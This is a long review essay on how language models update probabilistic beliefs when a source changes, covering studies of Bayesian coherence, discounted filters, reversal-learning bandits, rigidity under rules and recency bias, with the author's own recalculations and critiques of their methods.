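Gupta and colleagues describe this as local Bayesian updating with a slight discount, which is a fair description of the first three models in the table. A Bayesian who expects the source to change also discounts old evidence, so a value of 0.88 could come from overestimating how often the source switches. But the discount at a value of 0.31 is hard to call slight. A forecast made after a head would be 0.69 higher than one made after a tail, even if the coin had not changed. Such forecasts would suit a source whose results come in long runs, which independent flips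 of these coins do not produce.

A defender of the view could say the model had a strange prior about runs. To test that, researchers would have to vary the true switch rate and see whether the fitted γ changes as it would for a Bayesian. The experiment used only one pattern, a single switch halfway through, so it cannot distinguish a model with a poor but adjustable prior from one that forgets at a fixed rate whatever the source does.

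Larger models did not clearly do better. Within Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference to how predictions improved with more flips, and the largest model was often worse than smaller ones. *BayesBench* (2026) likewise found that larger models often became overconfident about coins.

### Comparing a model with itself

The coin study judges models against a known coin. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, instead ask whether a model's probabilities fit together, so that a poor prior does not count against it. In one of their examples, the model completes the sentence "My favourite author is" with either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers record three ratios:

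- **Prior odds:** how likely the model is to write one name rather than the other before it sees any evidence.
- **Likelihood ratio:** how much more likely it is to write "I prefer reading social observers" after one name than after the other.
- **Posterior odds:** how likely it is to write one name rather than the other once the prompt includes that sentence.

For a Bayesian, the change in the log odds equals the log likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these two quantities, measured over 6,460 comparisons on topics from ten categories. It was 0.66 for a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across five model families, the correlation between the coefficient and the log of model size was 0.91.

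The coefficient shows whether stronger evidence tends to produce larger updates, but not how large they are overall. A model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would still get a perfect score of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope, which is 1 for a Bayesian. The slope was below 1 for every model, and 0.46 for the larger Llama model. On average, that model would treat evidence of 9 to 1 as if it were about 2.7 to 1.

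This looks like conservatism, although part of it may come from the measurement. Random error in the likelihood ratios would flatten the slope, and Imran and colleagues found that the slope was also related to how improbable the evidence sentences were. It is harder to attribute the direction of the updates to measurement, since about a quarter went the wrong way even in the best models they list. The study supports the claim that larger models are more coherent, but it does not show that their updates are correct. It tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

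### Hidden states in the prompt

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained Qwen and Llama models on long records of repeated switching, which the tests with authors and coins lacked. They gave the models sequences from 234 hidden Markov settings, with up to 2,048 symbols in the prompt, and asked for the next symbol. The models had to learn the probabilities from the sequence itself, while the benchmark algorithm knew the true probabilities.

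Although the models had no training on the task, their accuracy approached this benchmark when the source was fairly predictable and its states changed quickly. They also learned faster and more reliably than Baum–Welch, the standard statistical method for fitting such a source. However, when the states change quickly, older symbols carry little information about the current state, and Dai and colleagues show that a predictor that sees only the last few symbols can do almost as well as the full algorithm. High accuracy in those settings is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the hidden state as a Bayesian would.

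Tracking matters more when a state lasts a long time, and in those settings the models learned later or failed to reach the benchmark. Dai and colleagues use a measure of persistence that equals 1 − 2q for a two-state source that switches at rate q in both directions. Their settings run from 0.5 to 0.99, which for such a source means switch rates from 0.25 down to 0.005. At the lowest rate, a prompt of 2,048 symbols would contain only about ten switches. The benchmark algorithm also did worse and needed longer sequences in the difficult settings, so some of the models' difficulty is unavoidable. But in practice, many sources switch rarely, and a user with two years of monthly sales has only 24 observations.

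### Does made-up data change the forecast?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that language models fail a basic test of Bayesian updating. Suppose a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial, and a model gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. The company asks the model to invent results for some of the missing patients, adds them to the prompt and asks for a new forecast. A run of invented recoveries may raise the forecast, and a run of invented failures may lower it. But the average forecast over many repetitions should stay at 60%, because the model has received no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the average drifts to 70%, the model has in effect learned from data it made up.

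Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data. With 50 coin-like observations in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. With data from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. In some models, uncertainty also fell too slowly as real data accumulated. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

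Their test applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, as in a trial where it doesn't matter which patient comes first. When the source can switch, order does carry information. An observer might be certain that the current source is the red urn from a 90/10 pair, and know that the source switches in either direction with probability 0.02 before each draw. This observer gives the next ball a probability of 0.88 of being red, but gives the fiftieth only 0.55. The forecast drifts because the source may switch in the meantime, even though the observer is perfectly Bayesian. Drift alone therefore can't distinguish an incoherent model from one that expects the source to change.

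This weakens the objection for switching tasks, but it isn't evidence for the view. Falck and colleagues' data came from sources that never switched. Explaining the drift as a poor prior would require showing that the drift matches a particular prior belief about switching, and that this belief weakens over a long prompt with no switch.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply differently. They accept that models violate the exact rules and ask how much accuracy the models lose as a result. They measure error in bits, on a scale where predicting a fair coin gives an error of one bit per flip. To rule out extreme errors, they first mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into the models' predictions. After 256 observations of a two-outcome source, the errors of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were only 0.020 and 0.011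 bits per prediction larger than a Bayesian's.

After 256 observations, even the observed frequency of heads is close to the Bayesian forecast, so the models' small gap from that forecast is only weak evidence that they update correctly. The frequency and the Bayesian forecast differ more in short prompts, where Chlon and colleagues found the models closer to the Bayesian forecast. They also show that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same data reduces the gap. This doesn't work when the source can switch, because shuffling the observations destroys the evidence of when it changed.

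The drift can also fade by itself. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model repeatedly answer the same multiple-choice question while its earlier answers stayed in the prompt. On average, its probabilities shifted over the first five or so answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for coherence but do not prove it. Their task also included no new evidence from outside, so it is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a real change.

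### When the prompt asks for Bayes' rule

The evidence for this view is much stronger when a model can work through the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of protein with made-up names and random probabilities, so that models could not rely on memory. They gave each model a prior and a series of experimental results, and compared its answer with the exact posterior. Models that answered directly generally broke Bayes' rule. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, computed the exact posterior and stayed accurate over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also came close to the correct posterior in problems that have no exact formula. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to update in a Bayesian way, but these models did so using only reasoning and code.

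Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, separate a model's calculation from the assumptions behind it. They tested ten configurations of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, each a model at a particular level of reasoning effort. Each prompt gave the contents of two urns, the prior probability of each urn and the colour of one chip, and told the model to use Bayes' rule. A second participant then reported the colour of another chip. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model did not know this and had to state how reliable it thought the reporter was.

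In nine of the ten configurations, the models combined the evidence almost exactly, given the reliability they had stated. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answer after the first chip was typically off by enough to turn 50% into about 54%.

The stated reliabilities were often far from 0.8. GPT-5.6-terra, the larger OpenAI model, answered 0.5, which makes a report uninformative, in more than a third of sessions and 1.0 in most of the rest. Claude Opus 5 never answered 0.5 and averaged about 0.9. With 90/10 urns and even prior odds, a red report should raise the probability of the red urn to 0.74 if the reporter is right 80% of the time. The same correct calculation gives 0.50 with a reliability of 0.5 and 0.90 with a reliability of 1.

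Feedback corrected these assumptions. In a longer version of the game, the researchers scored the model's stated reliability and told it after each round whether the report had been true. Over twelve rounds, GPT-5.6-luna, the smaller OpenAI model, raised the average reliability it assigned to a reporter from 0.51 to 0.76. The average followed Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one to the record. A Bayesian with no initial opinion about the reporter would do the same. This is the clearest case in these studies of a current model starting from a poor prior and updating it correctly.

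However, the urn never changed during a session, so the study did not test the drift step. The starting assumptions were also unstable. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-luna answered 0.5 for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white, although the evidence was identical. A poor but fixed prior would produce predictable errors, which a user could correct after seeing a few answers. If a model's guess at the switch rate of a series is equally unstable, an irrelevant detail in the prompt could change how it interprets the same sales figures, even if every later step of its calculation is correct.

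## The view that models cling to the old pattern

A second view holds that models mostly err by sticking to the old pattern after the source has switched, whereas an unstable guess at the switch rate can cause errors in either direction. Slow adjustment alone doesn't establish this view, because a Bayesian who believes switches are rare will also adjust slowly. Better evidence would come from models that stick to the old pattern even when told in the prompt to expect changes, or after seeing more contrary evidence than a Bayesian with a sensible prior would need to change its predictions.

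### Two planets and a hidden switch

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) cast the model as a space explorer who chose between two planets, E and V, 250 times. Each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. The task had three hidden states. In one, E won 80% of the time and V won 20%. In another, these chances were reversed, and in the third, both planets won half the time. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that the better planet might change several times and that even the better planet would sometimes lose. They also listed every earlier choice and outcome, and required a one-letter answer.

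A state ended when the model had chosen the target planet in seven of its last ten trials, or after 16 trials. The target was the better planet or, in a tie, the planet that had been worse in the previous state. Under the fixed schedule, the states cycled in the order E better, tie, V better. Under the random schedule, the program picked the next state at random from the other two. Each model completed 200 runs under each schedule. The three models date from around the end of 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The human figures appear to come from an earlier experiment.

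| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 21% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
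| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 4% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |

Perseveration means continuing to choose the formerly best option after a switch, measured here by the number of trials in a row that a player does so. Regret measures how many coins a player forgoes through bad choices over at most 20 trials after a switch. Choosing a planet that wins 20% of the time over one that wins 80% of the time adds 60 coins to regret.

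All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after far fewer losses than people did. Staying after a loss isn't necessarily a mistake. Leaving ties aside, one loss favours the other planet by 4 to 1. A Bayesian who was 90% sure that E was better would still favour it after one loss, at odds of 2.25 to 1, and would switch only after a second. Wang, Ward and Zhang compared the models with people, not with a Bayesian, so the human switching rate of 50% is not a standard of correctness.

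But DeepSeek's rate is too low by any standard. If it had the same 3.5% chance of switching after every loss, it would keep its choice through ten losses in a row 70% of the time, even though ten losses are evidence of about a million to one. If Gemini and GPT-5.2 under the fixed schedule also had constant chances of switching, they would keep their choices through four losses in a row about a third of the time, despite evidence of 256 to 1. The case against these two is weaker because their real rates may rise as losses accumulate.

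It is hard to judge any of this from total wins. A player who tossed a coin on every trial would win 125 times on average, because the two planets' chances always add up to 100%. People won only 12 more than that, since the better planet stops being better soon after a player has settled on it. DeepSeek's 84 wins under the fixed schedule are still remarkably few, because a player who chose the same planet 250 times would win at least 100. DeepSeek's regret of 812 coins amounts to 13 or 14 wrong choices per state, while a player who never switched would average 480 coins. Persistence alone can't produce a result that bad, so the model must also have switched planets at the wrong times, perhaps reaching the better one shortly before the planets reversed.

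### What the perseveration figure counts

All three models perseverated more under the random schedule, but they also had lower regret and won more often. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that the models respond to unpredictability by committing more firmly to a choice. Their definition of perseveration suggests a simpler explanation.

For each state with a better planet, the formula counts how many times in a row the model chooses the planet that was best in the previous such state. Under the fixed schedule, that planet is always the wrong choice, because states that favour E alternate with states that favour V. Under the random schedule, a state that favours E can lead to a tie and then back to E. Half of all ties lead back to the planet that was best before, and the states that follow these ties make up a quarter of the states in the count. In those states, staying with the old planet is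 correct. Wang, Ward and Zhang describe their results as following "true reversals", but the formula does not exclude these cases.

The formula also keeps counting after the state has ended, even through later states in which the model's choice has become right again. This is how DeepSeek's average can reach 19.6 or 27.4 trials when no state lasts longer than 16. The figures therefore don't measure how long a model took to respond to each switch.

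Together, these two features could explain most of the puzzle. If Gemini and GPT-5.2 respond to a real reversal in the same way under both schedules, and have no regret in the quarter of states where staying is correct, their regret under the random schedule should be three quarters of the fixed figure, or 303 coins for Gemini and 344 for GPT-5.2. The actual figures are 317 and 369. To produce the higher perseveration, the counts in that quarter of states would have to average about 18 trials for Gemini and 22 for GPT-5.2. This is plausible because a model that stays with the right planet will end the state within about ten trials, and the count then continues into the next state.

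DeepSeek's regret fell by more than a quarter, so the schedule must have affected it in some other way. A random order may have disrupted its unlucky timing. Recalculating the measure for real reversals only, and stopping each count at the end of the state, would show whether any extra commitment remains. The low rate of switching after losses does not depend on that recalculation, because Wang, Ward and Zhang calculated it only from pairs of trials within the same state.

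### Learning from losses

To find out why the language models clung to the old pattern, Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a standard learning model to the choices. The learning model gives each planet a value, starting at 0. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and each outcome moves the chosen planet's value a fraction of the way towards that number. This fraction is the learning rate, and there is one rate for gains and another for losses. Another parameter sets how consistently the player chooses the planet with the higher value.

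Under the fixed schedule, the learning rate for losses was 0.03 for DeepSeek, 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Gemini, compared with 0.76 for people. A single loss would lower a planet's value from 0.8 to 0.75 for DeepSeek, 0.59 for GPT-5.2, 0.33 for Gemini and −0.56 for people. DeepSeek's learning rate for gains was 0.42, so it learned about 16 times as much from a win as from a loss.

Gemini learned almost equally from wins and losses, at rates of 0.25 and 0.26, but chose much more consistently than people did. If two planets differed in value by 0.3, it would pick the better one 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a person. A model can therefore stick with an old pattern either because it ignores losses or because it reliably picks the option it values slightly more.

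But the fitted rates depend on the learning model. In a second version, where a win for one planet also lowers the value of the other, Gemini's rates are no longer balanced, at 0.37 for gains and 0.14 for losses. Wang, Ward and Zhang advise against treating the rates as psychological constants. Neither version includes a belief that the source may switch, so a low learning rate could also come from a Bayesian who underestimates the switch rate. As in the coin study, the design can't distinguish such a Bayesian from a slow learner, because both schedules used the same rule for ending a state.

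The same team had already found low switching rates in a task where the chances of a reward stayed fixed. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets 100 times. (Psychologists call such tasks bandits, after slot machines.) When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models nearly always tried planet X first and then tended to stay with whichever planet had given rewards early on. At the least random setting, they switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. In at least 90% of runs, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time, whereas people split their choices about evenly.

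This habit is at most a small error in a fixed bandit. Staying with one planet loses nothing when both are equally rewarding. When one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one on at least 95% of trials at the same setting, which is close to ideal. The habit would lose much reward only if the source switched, and these models were given no sign that it would.

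All models except DeepSeek switched more often in the reversal task than in the fixed one, but this doesn't show that they tracked the source better. A failure in the reversal task took coins away, while in the fixed task the explorer just found nothing. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that negative rewards make models explore substantially more than equivalent positive ones. The reversal study also used newer models and warned them about changes.

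Training on human choices does not necessarily fix the problem. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model that its developers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur responded weakly to a single reversal, and in some runs it never switched away from the option that had stopped giving rewards.

### Rules and earlier answers

A sentence in the prompt can make a model much more rigid. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026), four models played rock–paper–scissors and chose an opponent, Sam or Alex, for each round. For the first 40 rounds, choosing the weaker opponent, for example Sam, gave a 70% chance of winning and a 15% chance of losing. The chances then reversed for another 40 rounds. Some prompts included a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which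 became false halfway through.

Putting the rule in the prompt made all four models less sensitive to the reversal. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast kept following the rule almost completely, while Gemini 3 Flash was more sensitive to the reversal and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed flexible. Extended reasoning had a limited effect that differed between models. All four were frontier models in January 2026, so these results are almost a year old.

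A Bayesian who trusts the user would also start with a strong belief that Sam is weak, but that trust can't justify following the rule for another 40 rounds. If choosing Sam now meant losing 70% of the time and winning 15%, each loss would favor a change by nearly 5 to 1. Nine more losses than wins would overcome prior odds of a million to one, and a player who stuck with Sam for those 40 rounds could expect 22 more losses than wins. Unless the model reads the sentence as an instruction to choose Sam, this is clinging in the strict sense.

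Models can also stick to their own earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. They showed the model its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 39% and 85%.

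Seeing its own answer left the model about 21 percentage points more confident than a Bayesian would have been, even when the advice contained no information. The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model. Simple copying can't explain the effect. On a very easy question, the model changed the displayed answer 8.8% of the time when it was the model's own correct answer, but 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one.

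However, the same model gave opposing advice too much weight. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. For example, someone who is 80% sure and gets opposing advice from a source that is right 70% of the time should drop to 63%. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave them at 36%, so they would change their answer.

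The two biases partly cancel out. When the model could see its answer and the advice opposed it, its final confidence was only about 9 points too high. So the same model can seem to change its answers too rarely or too readily, depending on what the prompt shows. Kumaran and colleagues found both biases in GPT-4o. They also found the bias toward earlier answers in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but could not measure its confidence. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

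In the reversal task, every prompt listed the model's own earlier choices, so some of the perseveration may come from a tendency to stick with those choices rather than from misjudging the source. This would also fit the coin experiments of Gupta and colleagues, in which models had made no choices of their own and discarded the old coin's results fairly quickly. A simple test would be to present the planet choices as another player's record.

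### Choices, beliefs and one-letter answers

All the reversal results so far measure choices, which are an imperfect guide to beliefs. A model might rate V as probably better now and still choose E. The models also had to answer with one letter, so they could not write out any reasoning, and they might adapt well if they could.

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying the answer format in a similar task. Sixteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, chose between two options whose chances of reward reversed after 20 trials. Some answered directly, some freely, and some had to reason step by step, but the format made little difference. The lowest scorers stayed rigid after the reversal, while most models repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss. This is nearly the opposite of DeepSeek's behaviour in the planet task, and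 it is evidence against clinging as a general trait of language models.

Another test in the same benchmark fits the view better. The models sorted cards by shape, then by colour, then by number, and had to infer each new rule from feedback. Average accuracy fell from 80% under the first rule to 44% under the second and 26% under the third, as models kept going back to sorting by shape. This happened even with o1-preview, a reasoning model.

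More recent models show a similar problem when working as agents. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models several groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group changed without warning during a 90-turn session. A tool from the wrong group always failed, so the evidence was much clearer than in the planet task. Most of the models could also reason before acting.

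For comparison, Ye continued some sessions with no change. After a change to a group that had never worked before, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only failing tools on 34% of turns, compared with 6% without a change. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 13% and 2%. GPT-5.5 usually called the working tool alongside others that failed. This lowered its accuracy score, which counts every call to a failing group, but most of its tasks still succeeded.

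A short instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's accuracy score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models hardly improved. The stronger models could therefore adapt, but often didn't without the instruction.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure beliefs more directly, by testing whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons. A Bayesian's starting belief should not predict the change, by the same martingale property that Falck and colleagues tested with invented data. The chance of a switch complicated that test, but it doesn't matter here because each belief concerns one fixed question.

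The Martingale Score is the slope of a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief. If the score is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average move 6 percentage points further upwards than one that starts at 20%. A positive score means that models tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

They tested six models with three kinds of prompt on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, the score was negative in 12 of 18 combinations and never statistically significant.

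A model could also get a positive score by starting too cautiously, for example by saying 60% when it already had reason to believe 80%, then moving up to 80%. But higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests the added confidence was often unjustified. The study has other limits as a test of clinging. No new evidence arrived while the models reasoned, so the scores don't show how they respond when a source changes. Another model, usually GPT-4o, estimated their beliefs from the text, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

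*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) does track the beliefs of agents in simulated environments as new evidence arrives. The researchers measured an agent's belief before an action, after the action, and again after the agent had seen the result. In cases where the agent went on to ignore the result, it had formed its belief right after the action and failed to update it on seeing the result. In these cases, the agent's choice did reflect its belief. But the researchers looked at cases where something had already gone wrong, so their findings don't show how common the failure is.

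The newest evidence comes from *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models released in 2026. The models had to work out a hidden rule linking facts about a case to the best action, and partway through, the rule changed without notice. They could run as many test cases as they liked. Before the change and again at the end, they stated which factors they thought mattered. The two statements were identical in 36% of the relevant episodes, and in 66% of GPT-6 Luna's.

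The six models that had learned the rule reasonably well lost an average of 27 points of accuracy immediately after it changed, and none fully recovered. But the best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, were also much better at identifying what had changed, and GPT-6 Sol scored about the same whether or not the rule changed.

A model may leave its statement unchanged because it has too little evidence, rather than because it resists the evidence it has. By default, the benchmark removed past cases from the prompt and left only the payoffs and the model's own tests. After the change, GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one of its earlier tests per episode on average. It had some sign from its payoffs that something was wrong, but little evidence about what had changed. Even if it had updated correctly on the evidence in the prompt, it would still have lacked the results of the tests it didn't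 run.

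## The view that models overweight recent evidence and neglect base rates

A third view is that models err in the opposite direction, treating the latest few observations as if they were most of the evidence. Such a model would abandon a good estimate after a short run of odd results, or ignore how rare something is after one striking case. It might also forecast the coming year by assuming that last month's growth will continue.

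In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) put this idea into a formula. Their discounted filter applies Bayes' rule as usual, but first weakens the old belief by raising it to the power γ, the discount factor:

new belief ∝ (old belief)^γ × likelihood of the new observation

Raising a belief to a power γ below 1 flattens it. With γ = 0.5, for example, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 before the new evidence arrives. Base-rate neglect weakens the prior odds in the same way, so the discounted filter amounts to a little base-rate neglect at every observation.

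### Forgetting at a fixed rate

For a die, as for a coin, the power multiplies every old count by γ before the new roll adds 1. Suppose a loaded die lands on three 50 times in a row, and is then swapped for another that lands on five ten times in a row. A learner that forgets nothing puts 10/60 of the weight, or 17%, on five. With γ = 0.9, the latest five counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. The ten fives add up to 6.5, while the fifty threes have shrunk to 3.5, so five now has 65% of the weight. This learner needs only seven fives before five outweighs three, while the learner that forgets nothing needs 51. These figures leave out the prior.

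Adapting this quickly makes the learner less accurate when the source doesn't change. With γ = 0.9, the weights never add up to more than ten rolls, however long the source has stayed the same. If such a learner watched a fair coin, its estimate of the chance of heads would typically be about 11 percentage points off, whether it had seen fifty flips or a thousand. A learner that forgot nothing would typically be less than 2 points off after a thousand flips.

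Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of forgetting in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Each model read 100 observations, with one switch after the fiftieth. In one task, the switch changed a die's favoured face, and in the other, it moved the centre of scattered readings from 2 to −2. Before each observation, they recorded the probabilities the model gave each possible outcome. They then searched for the γ that brought the filter's forecasts closest to the model's over all 100 steps.

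The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks. It was lower in the instruction-tuned versions, and each model family had a similar value in both tasks. The gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was usually less than 13% of the total error, and the rest was the gap between that filter and the true probabilities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models update in a principled way and that most of their error comes from poor priors and discounting.

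That conclusion depends on how they sort the errors. They count discounting as a wrong assumption, not as faulty updating, so a model that forgot nearly everything after each roll would still count as updating correctly if some low γ described it. A share as small as 13% also doesn't show a close fit, because the total is bound to be large. Any filter that remembers the first 50 observations will be far from the truth just after the switch.

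### Forgetting prompted by surprise

A γ below 1 is weak evidence for this particular kind of forgetting, because when the source switches halfway through, any learner that adapts will look more like a filter that forgets than one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues cite Adams and MacKay but never fit the change-point filter as an alternative to their own.

The two filters give old readings less weight for different reasons, as the task with readings around 2 and −2 shows. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 1 and fifty readings have averaged exactly 2. A reading of 3 would be ordinary, but −2 would be very surprising. The table compares the discounted filter with a change-point filter that assumes one change per fifty readings on average and a new average that probably lies between −6 and 6.

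| Estimate of the current average | After a reading of 3 | After a reading of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted filter, γ = 0.9 | 2.10 | 1.60 |
| Change-point filter | 2.02 | −1.5 |

The discounted filter moves a tenth of the way to the new reading in both cases, so it would need seven readings of −2 to bring its estimate below zero. The change-point filter barely moves after the ordinary reading. After the surprising one, it assigns a 93% probability to a new regime and discards most of the old data. The people who tracked jumping beams behaved more like the change-point filter, correcting by a larger fraction after a larger miss. Plotting each model's corrections against the size of its misses would show which filter describes it better.

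Zhang and colleagues also never varied how often the source switched, so their study, like the earlier coin experiment, can't show whether a model adjusts its forgetting to the source. For example, when a source alternates between two known states and the odds are near even, the right γ is about 0.9 for a switch rate of 0.05 and about 0.3 for a rate of 0.35.

Their evidence from inside the models is inconclusive. In one model, they sorted the internal states at each step into two groups, and the boundary fell almost exactly at the switch. But the states also reflect the latest outcomes in the prompt, which changed at the same point, so the boundary alone doesn't establish that the model registered a sudden change.

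The paper contradicts itself about attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier parts of the prompt. Its introduction says that the quality of the updates is unrelated to how much attention goes to past evidence, but its results section describes attention as a primary influence. That section reports a correlation of −0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B on the die task, meaning that the model stayed closer to its best-fitting filter when more of its attention went to past evidence. The correlation could arise without any causal link if both quantities change as the prompt grows. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between attention and the quality of the estimates in their coin task. The cause of the discounting therefore remains unknown.

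### How much an old belief is worth

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting without assuming a particular filter. They showed nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a record of 64 coin flips, then added 16 new flips "of this coin" and calculated how many new flips the old record was worth. For a Bayesian who takes the coin to be fixed, it is worth 64. When the models stated an estimate directly, it was worth between 20 and 53, so each new flip counted for roughly 1.2 to 3.2 times as much as an old one. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

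This is good evidence that models overweight new data, and it covers far larger models than Zhang and colleagues tested. However, it doesn't suggest that models forget old data at a steady rate. When the prompt gave only the totals of the 64 old flips, those flips counted as much as anywhere from 9 to 151 new ones, depending on the model and the question. A belief that coins sometimes change could explain a figure below 64, but not one of 151.

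The implied discount factor also varies between studies. Li and colleagues found that, in Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for the next flip, the record of 64 flips counted for only as much as 17 new ones, hardly more than a record of 32 did. Forgetting at a fixed rate, with a γ of about 0.96, would produce such a ceiling. But Gupta and colleagues' coin experiment yielded a γ of 0.47 for the instruction-tuned Llama of the same size, at which 16 new flips would remove almost all of the old record's influence. A fitted γ therefore seems specific to a model and prompt, and cannot safely be applied to a different pairing.

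Models may favour recent data partly for reasons unrelated to any inference about the source. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) used prompts in which one word recurred among random words, and tested which of the words that had followed it a model predicted would come next. Although nothing in the random words suggested that the source had changed, Mistral favoured those near the end of the prompt. Falcon-Mamba, which has a different architecture, favoured those near the beginning.

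Recency effects also appear in choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), GPT and Gemini models chose repeatedly between options and saw the outcomes. In two of the four tasks, their rate of picking the better option depended strongly on the previous outcome but not on earlier ones. People drew on a longer stretch of experience.

### Three errors that look alike

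A model that gives too high a probability after new evidence may be overweighting that evidence, neglecting the prior, or stating its conclusion too confidently. For example, suppose a claim has a prior probability of 20% and an observation favours it by 9 to 1. Bayes' rule gives 69%. The table shows the answer each error would produce here, and the answer it would produce if the observation carried no information. The size of each error was chosen so that the answers in the first case are similar.

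| Error | Evidence of 9 to 1 | Uninformative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 20% |
| Overweights the evidence (likelihood ratio to the power 1.5) | 87% | 20% |
| Neglects the prior (prior odds to the power 0.5) | 82% | 33% |
| Overconfident (final odds squared) | 84% | 6% |

The three errors are easy to tell apart when the evidence is uninformative, which is hard to do when it is strong. Few studies test models with uninformative evidence, so readers have to infer the reason for an extreme answer from other features of the design.

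*BayesBench* mainly shows overconfidence. The study tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The models saw 100 flips, usually one per message. The smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too close to 0 or 100%. By comparison, a Bayesian with no initial opinion who sees 75 heads in 100 flips gives heads a probability of 0.75.

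The wording of the question is a more likely explanation for the extreme forecasts than forgetting. Forgetting is unlikely because each question after the first flip included the running totals of heads and tails. The prompt told the model to predict the next flip and answer with only "A" or "B", and the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters. If a coin favours heads, "heads" is the best single answer every time, so a model could put 99% on the letter for heads even if it estimated the chance of heads at 75%.

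The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's forecasts were off by an average of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, but by 15 points with ten.

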